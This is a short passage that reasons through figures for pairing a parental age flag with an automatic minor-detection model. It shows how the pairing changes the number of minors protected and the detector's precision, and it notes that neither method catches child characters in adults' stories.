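A flag could work alongside a detector. If parents had set it for 200 of the 500 minors in the age example, Zhang's detector would find about 271 of the other 300, raising the total protected from 452 to 471. But the detector would have fewer minors left to find and would still wrongly flag 594 adults, so the share of its alarms that were right would fall from 43% to 31%. That strengthens the case for keeping its automatic responses mild. Neither a flag nor an age check would detect a child character in an adult's story, so an operator would still need to monitor the story itself.
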